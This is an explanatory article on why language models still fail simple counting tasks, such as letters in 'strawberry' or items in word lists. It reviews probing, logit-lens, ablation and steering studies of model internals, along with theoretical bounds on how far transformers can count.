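# Simple tasks that AI models keep failing, and what the failures show about internal representations

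## What a simple failure can show about a model's internals

Large language models are neural networks that take in text, and in many cases images, and answer in text. In late 2026, the strongest do research mathematics but still sometimes fail questions that most people answer easily. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The same page shows a picture of coffee mugs, and models from several companies miscounted the ones without steam.

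A simple failure is an error on a task that most people do easily and without training. A persistent failure is a simple failure that recurs in several successive generations of models, even if less often. Persistent failures are more informative because each generation brings new data and training methods, so an error that recurs despite these changes is probably not an accident of one training run. They raise the question of whether a model that miscounts lacks an internal representation of the count or has one and doesn't use it. They also raise the question of whether the failure helps predict where more capable systems will go wrong.

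This mix of strength and weakness is usually called "jagged intelligence". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, proposed the term in a July 2024 social media post. As an example, he used a leading model that had just wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the wording further back. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had replied to Karpathy's post that he and his co-authors described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it.

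Jaggedness only makes sense relative to people, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's score on each task in standard deviations above or below a human average. In its worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the average on both tests, by 2.29 and 0.47. Because a weakness can disappear in one generation, a low score from a single model does not show that the failure is persistent.

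A task that is easy for people can be hard for a network. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The network solved 99.9 percent of randomly scrambled boards, but on a board one move from completion it made a few wrong moves and then an impossible one. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent. Bhatia attributes the failure to the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the data included almost none.

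That explanation doesn't require looking inside the network, but it fits counting poorly because short lists and small numbers are common in ordinary text. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) sort failures into those intrinsic to the architecture, those confined to one field of application, and those in which small changes to a question make performance unstable. They also note that researchers mostly assess reasoning from outputs. Several different internal faults could produce an output of "8", and telling them apart requires some idea of how a model is built.

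### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns every token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the vectors as a shared communication channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

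$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention term has gone in. Because layers only add, a layer can remove earlier information only by adding something that cancels or swamps it.

Attention moves information between positions, so facts about ten separate words can end up in the vector at one position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the output head multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

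A vision-language model usually has an image encoder in front of the language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A connecting network converts these vectors into the language model's format, and they enter the residual stream alongside the text tokens. Later layers cannot recover any detail the encoder drops.

### Ten words and the answer "8"

Suppose a researcher asks a model to count the words in a list of ten, and it answers "8". One possible cause is a missing representation, meaning that nothing in the model's activations (the vectors it computes while producing its answer) corresponds to ten.

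In a crowded representation, the count is present but overlaps with other information, so ten is hard to tell from nine or eleven. Barez and colleagues describe a possible cause called superposition, which they treat as a hypothesis about large language models. A model that stores many more features than its vectors have dimensions cannot make every feature's direction perpendicular to all the others, and features whose directions are only nearly perpendicular interfere with each other slightly.

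Suppose a model is asked to count ten items and answers "8". This may be a readout failure, in which the model represents the correct count internally but doesn't use it in its answer. The model may also be able to count but use that ability inconsistently, in which case "8" was an unlucky sample.

Inconsistent use of an ability is the easiest diagnosis to check, because the researcher only has to ask again. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of k attempts. A high pass@k with a much lower pass^k suggests that the model has the ability but uses it unreliably, and Kelly and colleagues built their exam around that gap. The gap is not conclusive, because a model that guesses between 8 and 12 will also sometimes be right when the answer is 10. A researcher can't distinguish such guessing from an unreliable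 readout by the answers alone.

For the other diagnoses the researcher has to open the model, and the usual first tool is a linear probe. The researcher runs the model on many lists of known length, saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at the position just before the answer, and fits a formula

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

so that $\hat{y}$ comes as close as possible to the true count. Then comes the list that the model got wrong. If the probe gives 10.1, the count was there, which favours a readout failure. If its estimates for ten-word lists scatter from 8 to 12, and scatter more widely as lists grow, a crowded representation is the better guess. If no probe at any layer beats guessing, the representation may be missing, although Barez and colleagues warn against concluding this from low accuracy alone, since the model may encode the count in a form that a linear formula cannot pick up.

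A probe's estimate rounds to the right whole number only if its error is below half an item, and some common measures of fit don't show whether it is. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports probes on the model Qwen3-8B with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the counts that the probe accounts for) of up to 0.997. That is strong evidence that the stream carries information about quantity, but if counts ran evenly from 1 to 50, an $R^2$ of 0.997 would still leave a typical error of about 0.8 items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests exactness directly and found that the noise in a linear readout exceeded half an item in most of the places examined.

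The logit lens shows what the model would answer if it stopped early. It applies the output head to an intermediate layer, computing $W_U h_\ell$ instead of $W_U$ times the final vector. In a forty-layer model, the researcher might find that "10" leads among the number tokens from layer 25 to layer 33, and that "8" overtakes it at layer 35. A late flip like this suggests a readout failure and identifies which layers to examine. Nonsense from an early layer proves little, because the output head is fitted to the last layer's format, and earlier layers may organise the same information differently.

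Ablation means switching off a component and checking whether the behaviour changes. Here the researcher would replace the output of the MLP block in layer 35 with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. If the model stops answering "8", the block helped produce the error. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, ran a similar experiment on lists of repeated words and traced the wrong answer to a late MLP block.

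Steering adds a direction to $h$ instead of removing one. The researcher averages the vectors $h$ over many ten-word lists and subtracts the average over eight-word lists to get $v$. While the model processes the failing list, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answer changes from "8" to "10", the direction $v$ influences the answer, which a probe alone cannot establish.

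### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe is trained separately from the model it examines. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies this as the method's main limitation, because a probe can show that the model's activations correlate with a property but not whether the model uses that property. The correlation itself can also mislead in at least three ways.

A probe may read something that is only correlated with its target. A longer list has more tokens, so a probe for the number of words might really track the position of the last token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar confound. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning recovers the answer when the researchers patch it into another run. States from early positions do so more often, so a probe could score fairly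 well using position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in two models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For word lists, the equivalent precaution is to mix long and short words, so that lists with the same number of words have different numbers of tokens.

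A probe for the true count could also be detecting the answer the model is about to give, since the two usually match in a model that is usually right. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, guarded against this by scoring their probes only on lists the model had got wrong. Across seven models, the probes still recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of these cases. Probes trained on the model's actual answer reached only 40 to 76 percent on the same activations.

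A probe may also work only within the range of counts it was trained on. To check, researchers can hold out whole counts. They can train the probe on every length except seven and see whether it places seven between six and eight, or train it on lists of up to twelve words and test it on fifteen. Leaving out a middle value is the easier test. The probes of Ait Hou and colleagues interpolated within their training range but did not extrapolate beyond it, and the researchers infer that the models have an axis of limited resolution rather than an open-ended number line. A probe that sorts activations into fixed classes can't be tested this way, because it can't output a count absent from its training. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested its readouts on held-out counts throughout. Once lists exceeded what the model could count, no readout gave the exact number in more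 than 11 percent of cases. A weaker signal of rough magnitude remained in the early layers, which looks more like a blurred representation than an absent one.

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself. If activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe could count the words itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On labelling parts of speech in the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0.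 A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was slightly more accurate but much less trustworthy. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

Belinkov points out that such control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply to whole sentences. A count belongs to a whole list, so researchers tend to shuffle the labels across examples instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times for each target and reports how much the real probe reduces error relative to probes trained on the shuffled labels. This control is weaker than it may seem, because random labels have no pattern that carries over, and even a very flexible probe trained on them will score near chance on new examples. In the list-counting experiments, the shuffled baseline of about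 7 percent is roughly what blind guessing among the 13 list lengths would give. Comparing the real probe with this baseline rules out luck and leakage between training and test data, but the main protection against a probe that does its own counting is the probe's simplicity.

*RepProbe* (2026), which tests whether video models can count repeated actions, uses the simplest kind of probe, a linear map applied to the vector after the last layer. The output head is also a linear map applied to that vector, so it could use any count that the probe finds. This addresses the worry about flexible probes fairly well. It does not show that the head's actual weights pick up the direction that the probe found, and in a readout failure they presumably do not.

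Whether a model uses the information is a question for intervention. One method, amnesic probing, deletes from the activations whatever the probe was reading. With a single direction $w$, the researcher replaces $h$ by

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. The results so far are mixed. In Belinkov's account, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties that probes could read very well and often saw no large drop in performance, while Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations and improved its handling of singular and plural verbs. Nor does an unchanged score prove that the information was idle, because a model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

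Activation patching tests the opposite direction. The researcher runs the model on a ten-word list, copies the part of the activations that the probe reads, inserts it while the model processes an eight-word list, and checks whether the answer moves towards ten. Patching and steering give the strongest evidence of the methods described here, but they can also mislead, since an added vector may change more than the intended quantity. When Ait Hou and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 2 27B, the best setting corrected about 28 percent of the targeted wrong answers, but accuracy on lists the model had previously counted correctly fell from 100 to 35 percent.

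## Counting letters and list items in text

The best-known simple failure is miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Leading chatbots used to answer two instead of three. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives the standard explanation, tokenization. Before the text reaches the network, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with an identification number, so the model doesn't receive the word letter by letter. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. Common letter sequences end up as single tokens, and GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's.

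Tokenizers also differ in how they split words. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

Language models receive text as tokens instead of letters, but they can learn how tokens are spelled from other text, such as dictionaries, spelling lessons and typing errors. Tokenization therefore doesn't prove that a model miscounts letters because it has no representation of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether its activations contain the letters.

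Meanwhile, models got better at the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, users reported that GPT-4o gave wrong counts when it answered directly and correct ones when it used code, which works on single characters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered correctly when asked directly, but small variations still caused errors. Gemini, for example, failed when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question.

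Other reports from the period are less favourable. Dataconomy (2025) found that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry" in December 2025. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count them correctly, but TechRadar (2026) reported that users then got wrong answers by asking about "cranberry". These are single conversations, and a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. Still, they suggest that a correct answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

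Written reasoning helps because the model can spell the word out, which gives each letter its own token, but it doesn't prevent every error. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on five letter-counting questions, 100 times under each of two reasoning settings. The questions covered "raspberry", three invented words and a word without the target letter. The study graded only the final answer, because models routinely listed the letters correctly and then gave a wrong total. In those cases the model's text already contains the correct count, so diagnosing a readout failure doesn't require a probe.

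Outsiders can't easily test how a current commercial model performs without reasoning. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting in images, set Gemini 3.7 Flash to low effort and asked for only the number. The model still used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and its reasoning can't be switched off. Studies of what a network does in a single pass therefore use open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

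### Letter counts inside small models

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied letter counting in 12 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. They gave each model 10,000 unfinished sentences stating how many times a letter occurs in a word, and took the most probable next token as its answer. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33 percent. The base models did little better. Those from the Qwen and Gemma families nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the word. Instruction tuning made most models alternate between "1" and "2", with accuracy of around 40 percent.

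The researchers then trained a linear probe for each letter at each layer. At the last token of the word, the probes identified the correct count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers of every model. For a letter with four possible counts, zero to three, random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that tokenization hides the letters completely.

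Some of the information seems to be lost before the model answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90 percent for single tokens in the early layers and somewhat lower for whole words. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, accuracy was below 80 percent in every layer. A pure readout failure would leave the count intact at that position, so these results suggest a mixture of blurring and poor readout.

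Datta and colleagues emphasize the last layers more. They used the logit lens on about 100 failed prompts to track the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one. The final layer raised the probability of the usual wrong answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers call the components responsible "negative circuits" and say they suppress the correct answer.

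The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. On failed prompts, the wrong answer by definition ends up with a higher probability than the correct one. If the early layers give almost no probability to any digit, the gap between the two answers starts near zero and has to widen later, even if no component suppresses the correct answer. Activation patching offers some independent support for the conclusion, since one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer consistently pushed the model away from the correct count. But the researchers did not test whether switching off the late components would bring the correct answers back.

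They also did not run the kind of control tasks Hewitt and Liang proposed, arguing that their probes could not have memorised labels because no word appeared in both the training and the test data. That argument addresses memorisation well, but it leaves word length uncontrolled. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could partly predict letters by detecting length. Length alone seems unlikely to produce 80 percent accuracy, though it may account for part of it.

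Word length could also explain why the models did worse on words with more tokens, a result that seems to favour the tokenization account. Words with more tokens are usually longer and contain more repeated letters, so a model that always answered "1" would show the same trend even if tokenization had no effect on it.

### Ten apples, layer by layer

Lists of whole words avoid the problem of hidden letters. Venkatesh gave five small models a list that repeated the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked for the number of apples as a bare integer. The list came to ten tokens in every model. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8", and Llama-3.2-3B answered "14".

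Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers. The table covers the last six as the model processes the failing prompt. Each entry is the number from 1 to 19 that the logit lens ranks highest at that point.

| Layer | Entering the layer | After attention | After the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Up to layer 12, the model's top token overall is not a number, so the first two rows mean little. In layer 13, the top token is "12". It is still "12" after attention in layer 14, but the MLP block then changes it to "8", which remains the top token until the end. The correct answer, "10", is among the top five tokens from layer 14 onwards but is never the top one. When the list contains ten different words instead, the top token ends up as "10" in the last layers.

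A linear probe for the number of apples at the same layer (14) has an $R^2$ of 0.997. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that the MLP block then overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer. The other two failing models have a similar block, and in all three it is 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the layer-by-layer results don't support the word "overwrites" very well. Before the block acts, the leading number is 12, not 10, and it is 12 for every list length tested from 8 to 15. Judged by the logit lens, the block replaces one fixed number with another on these lists. When Venkatesh set the block's output to zero, the model still answered "8" for lists of 9, 10 and 11 apples, and "16" for lists of 12 and 15. For eight apples, where "8" had been correct, the answer changed to "7". The block helps produce the error, but removing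 it never gave a correct answer.

Llama-3.2-3B fits the conclusion better. The number entering its decisive block rises from 6 for seven apples to 10 for ten apples, then stays at 10 for longer lists. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output over lists of different words, the model answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. The model seems to have had a roughly correct count that the block's original output obscured.

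This model's answer depends heavily on the format. Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples restored the correct answer, and so did two of four rewordings of the question. In Llama-3.2-1B, ten repetitions of the digit "1" or "0" gave the correct answer of 10, but ten repetitions of ordinary words gave 8. The errors may come from a learned association between a particular format and a particular number, since a general inability to count to ten would not depend on such details.

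The position objection described earlier also applies to the probe, which may track where the prompt ends rather than how many apples it lists. Venkatesh trained and tested it on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of apples, from 3 to 15, so each extra apple moved the last token by one position. Testing the probe on each prompt after training it on the other 12 guards against memorisation, but a probe that tracks position could still pass, because position also predicts the count in the held-out prompt.

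There is some reason to doubt even the successful models. When Venkatesh replaced an apple in the middle of the list with a banana, Qwen2.5-3B still answered "10", the length of the list rather than the number of apples. But list length can't fully explain the models' answers, because Qwen2.5-7B answered "8" to the same prompt, and both models correctly answered "0" when every item was a banana.

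### Separating the count from the length

Gabriel Garcia's experiments in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* largely resolve the position objection. Garcia generated 4,320 short passages and asked how many cats each mentioned. He independently varied the number of cats, the passage length, the spacing of the mentions and the number of other animals, covering all 216 combinations. A probe that relied only on length would do badly on these passages.

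In a matched comparison on Qwen3-8B, with counts from one to nine, rounding the probe's estimate gave the correct number 98.7 percent of the time, while the model's highest-scoring digit was correct 13.7 percent of the time. Of the four studies of model internals discussed here, this one gives the best evidence that the activations contain a count and not just a length.

Garcia explains the gap between probe and model by geometry. The output head gives digit $k$ a score of $w_k^\top h$, where $h$ is the final vector and $w_k$ is the head's row of weights for that digit. Suppose that each additional cat moves $h$ a fixed step $u$ from a starting point $h_0$, so that $h = h_0 + nu$ for $n$ cats. The score is then

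$$w_k^\top h = w_k^\top h_0 + n\,\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $u$ and $w_k$. If the cosine is close to zero for every digit, a change in the count barely changes any digit's score. Garcia found cosines of at most 0.032 in absolute value at every layer, with a mean of 0.016. Random directions gave a mean of 0.013. A probe for the token the model was about to produce gave 0.115, so vectors this large can align with the output head when the model uses what they encode.

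However, the cosines are just as small when the model counts well. On more natural passages covering eight kinds of object, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7 percent of the time, and the mean cosine was 0.015. Near-perpendicular directions therefore can't be enough to cause the failure. The formula likely falls short because it leaves out the rest of the network. Later layers can convert a count into a digit in ways that a single fixed direction doesn't capture.

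Garcia also tried to repair the model by retraining only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9. This raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when the model could choose only among digits. When it could produce any token, accuracy was zero, because other tokens outscored the digits. Training these rows on the final vector amounts to fitting a linear classifier to that vector, which is another probe. Its success confirms that the information is present, but not that the original model used it.

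A larger fix, in which Garcia added a small set of trainable weights to the attention layers (a method called LoRA), worked in free generation. Accuracy rose to an average of 83.1 percent over five training runs on a mixture of counting and addition tasks. The training may have given the output access to an existing count, or it may have taught the model to count better.

A smaller comparison, with one run per version, doesn't fit the geometric account. Adding the weights to the MLP blocks gave 96 percent accuracy, although the logit lens ranked the correct digit only about 3,400th. Adding them to attention improved the rank to ninth but gave only 63.5 percent accuracy. If alignment with the output head were the main bottleneck, the version with the better rank should have counted more accurately.

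The effect was absent on two standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the directions for the answers already aligned with the output rows for A, B, C and D (cosines of 0.31 to 0.48), and retraining those rows made the model worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probes found almost no trace of the answer at the end of the question. The model has to work through several steps first, so the output head has no answer to read out at that point, and so the diagnosis applies only to tasks in which a model can compute the answer while reading the prompt.

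### The same lists in seven models

If all models miscounted because of a shared bottleneck at the input, they should make similar mistakes on the same lists. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this by giving seven models the same 1,300 prompts, each asking how many items were in a list of 3 to 15. The five kinds of list included common English words, rare words and random strings of consonants and digits. The table shows the accuracy on two of these kinds and the typical errors on common words.

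| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Slightly too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number for an odd length |
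| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |

Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy varied with list length in an especially odd way. It correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5 percent of lists of eleven, which it tended to count as twelve. Its accuracy was 75 percent at twelve words, 25 percent at thirteen, 85 percent at fourteen and zero at fifteen. If the representation simply became blurrier as lists grew, accuracy would decline more steadily.

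Every model did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. In one pair of example lists, eleven common words took 11 tokens and eleven random strings took 49. This is evidence against another simple version of the tokenization account, in which more tokens make counting harder. The researchers note that random strings are also more distinctive, which might make them easier to keep apart, so the result doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input.

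Their probes recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of the cases that the models got wrong. The position objection applies here too, because those figures come from lists of common words. Each such word in the example lists is one token, so the number of tokens rises with the number of items. Shuffled labels, held-out counts and a comparison probe for the model's actual answer address other worries. The researchers also mention a control that applies the probe for one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, to the other kinds of list. That check is more relevant, but the 85 to 96 percent figures don't depend on it.

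Another experiment doesn't show whether Qwen 2.5 32B counts items or words, because the model avoids odd answers. The researchers gave it lists in which one item was a two-word name such as "new york", so a list of ten items had eleven words. When the number of items was even, the model gave that number 65 to 78 percent of the time and the number of words, which was always odd, at most 12.5 percent of the time. With eleven items and twelve words, it answered "12" in 85 percent of cases, which fits both its preference for even numbers and a count of words.

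The probe mentioned earlier failed to extrapolate to lists longer than those it was trained on. The researchers trained one version on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its average estimate stayed just below 10 for all the longer lists, and it never rounded to the correct number. When they held out a single length between 11 and 14 and trained on all the others, the probe was right more than 70 percent of the time.

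The most direct test of a late readout failure is to change the late layers and see whether the answers improve. Ait Hou and colleagues took one late MLP block at a time and multiplied its output by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size. They chose the best layer on half of the failures at odd lengths and measured the result on the other half. The change corrected 20 percent of the errors in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of odd-to-even error, it corrected only 5.5 percent.

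An earlier trial on eight failures had suggested about 69 percent for Gemma, which the researchers attribute to selection bias. They also tried to predict where the fix would work from how strongly a model's wrong answers clustered on particular numbers. This rule predicted almost no effect in Mistral Small 24B, but the fix corrected 28 percent of its errors. Similar mistakes therefore don't imply that the same component is at fault, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which models a given fix will help.

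Even for Qwen, calling this a repair overstates the result. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the same change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A milder adjustment of the block's strength raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5 to 86.5 percent but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3 to 58.1 percent. The block clearly influences which number the model gives. But if it only hid a correct count, weakening it should improve the answers overall, and it mostly replaced some errors with others.

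### How far the models "know" the count

Garcia writes that "the model knows the count", and the other studies reach similar conclusions. There is good evidence that these models carry information about quantity that they don't fully use in their answers. Garcia's varied passages make it unlikely that this information is only a record of length, at least in Qwen3-8B and for counts up to nine. The position objection remains open for several of the other models.

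A model that knows a count should also be able to use it, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the influence of one block was removed, Llama-3.2-3B gave answers that were correct or off by one, but Llama-3.2-1B showed no similar effect. A readout failure best explains the errors in Llama-3.2-3B and in the mid-sized Qwen models, where the logit lens shows the correct digit leading in the middle layers but being overtaken in the late ones. A blurred representation probably also contributes to errors in letter counting, where accuracy at the answer position is lower.

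Asking a model to write out the list before answering nearly eliminates the errors. With that instruction, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B scored between 97 and 100 percent in Ait Hou and colleagues' tests. The models therefore have a way to count that they don't use when asked for just a number. This doesn't prove that they had the exact count beforehand, because with a numbered list the model only has to copy the last number it wrote.

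Reasoning without such an instruction is less dependable. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen trained to reason before answering, was right on only 45 percent of the common-word lists. Ordinary instruction tuning widened Qwen 2.5 32B's gap in accuracy between even and odd lengths from 47 to 77 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B also made the same odd-to-even mistakes when asked how many arguments they would pass to a software tool.

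All of these models have at most 72 billion parameters, which is small or mid-sized by current standards, and the layer-by-layer evidence comes mostly from models with 1 to 32 billion. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, accuracy on lists of common words rises with size, from 58 percent at 14 billion parameters to 86 percent at 72 billion, and the preference for even numbers weakens. None of the four studies examined the internals of a leading commercial model, so they don't show whether ChatGPT's error on "cranberry" has the same cause.

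## How high a transformer can count, and how exactly

The small models in the previous section often went wrong at around ten items. Perhaps a transformer can't count exactly much further than that in a single pass, however it is trained. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied this question mathematically in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. Their main task, query count, gives the network a list of n tokens and asks how many times the last token occurs. For the list "a a b b a c c d a", the last token is "a" and the answer is 4. The difficulty depends on the embedding dimension d, which is the number of entries in each token's vector, and the vocabulary size m, which is the number of different tokens that can appear.

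### Two ways to count in one pass

The simplest method builds a histogram. Suppose d and m are both 4, so each letter can have its own axis, with "a" as (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. An attention head that gives all nine positions equal weight outputs the average of their vectors, (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). Multiplying by 9 gives (4, 2, 2, 1). The residual stream at the last position still holds "a", so an MLP block can pick out the first entry, 4. The network also needs the length of the list, because attention averages the vectors instead of adding them. If the list appeared twice in a row, the average would be the same but the answer would be 8.

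The histogram needs perpendicular vectors, and a space can hold only as many of them as it has dimensions. Suppose the vectors have three entries instead of four, and "d" is assigned (1, 1, 1)/√3, which overlaps with the vectors for the other letters. The total is now (4.58, 2.58, 2.58). Reading along the direction for "a" gives 4.58 instead of 4, and reading along the direction for "d" gives 5.62 instead of 1.

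Yehudai and colleagues prove that once m is at least 2d, no choice of vectors avoids such errors. If d is 50, some pair of tokens must overlap by at least 0.1, so in a list with 50 copies of each, the histogram's count is off by about 5. At a more realistic d of 4,096, the guaranteed overlap is only 0.011, which shifts the count by about half an item in a list of 100 and by less than a tenth of an item in a list of ten. This crowding therefore can't explain why a model miscounts ten apples, unless its vectors overlap far more than they have to.

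The second method, which the paper calls CountAttend, works even when m is much larger than d. The last token attends only to copies of itself. Attention weights add up to 1, so the four copies of "a" get 1/4 each. If the last position carries a marker, the attention output contains that marker multiplied by 1/4, and the MLP block has to turn 1/4 into 4.

The MLP block therefore has to compute 1/x, which gets harder as the count grows. 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.17, but 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only 0.0001. A small amount of attention to non-matching tokens is enough to obscure that difference. To prevent this, the gap between the attention scores of matching and non-matching tokens has to grow with the logarithm of n.

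The MLP block also has to be wide. In the networks the paper analyses, it approximates the curve 1/x with straight segments, and more segments require more units. The paper's construction uses four units for each possible count, and one of its lemmas states that the width must grow in proportion to n. That lemma seems too strong. Its proof relies on the claim that no single segment can serve both k and k − 3, but a segment drawn from 1/100 to 1/97 misses the counts in between by only about 0.02. One segment can cover every count from 81 to 100 to within half an item. By this arithmetic, the required width grows with the square root of n. Blocks in real models have thousands of units, so for lists of a hundred items, precision is probably a bigger obstacle than width.

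### What the general bound implies

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on which method the network uses. For a network with L layers and H attention heads per layer, there is a list of N + 1 tokens on which

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{N}{2} - \frac{(HK_1K_2)^L\,R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

Here R is the maximum length of a token's vector, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention and MLP blocks can magnify a difference between two inputs. The proof uses a list of N copies of one token, followed by a query token. If the query matches the copies, the answer is about N, and otherwise it is about zero. When m vectors are packed into d dimensions, at least two of them must be close together. A network that can't magnify that difference enough gives nearly the same answer whichever of the two tokens with those vectors fills the list, so it is wrong by about N/2 in one of the two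 cases.

With d fixed, a larger vocabulary increases $m^{1/d}$, which shrinks the fraction and raises the bound towards N/2. The paper's commentary incorrectly describes $m^{1/d}$ as approaching 1 when m grows.

The formula also indicates that the theorem constrains current models very little. For a toy network with d = 2 and m = 10,000, the denominator is 99. With d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, which is closer to a real language model, it is about 0.0028. Even if R and the product $HK_1K_2$ were both only 1, the bound would be N/2 − 355, which is negative, and so rules out nothing, for any N below 710. Larger weights and more layers weaken it further.

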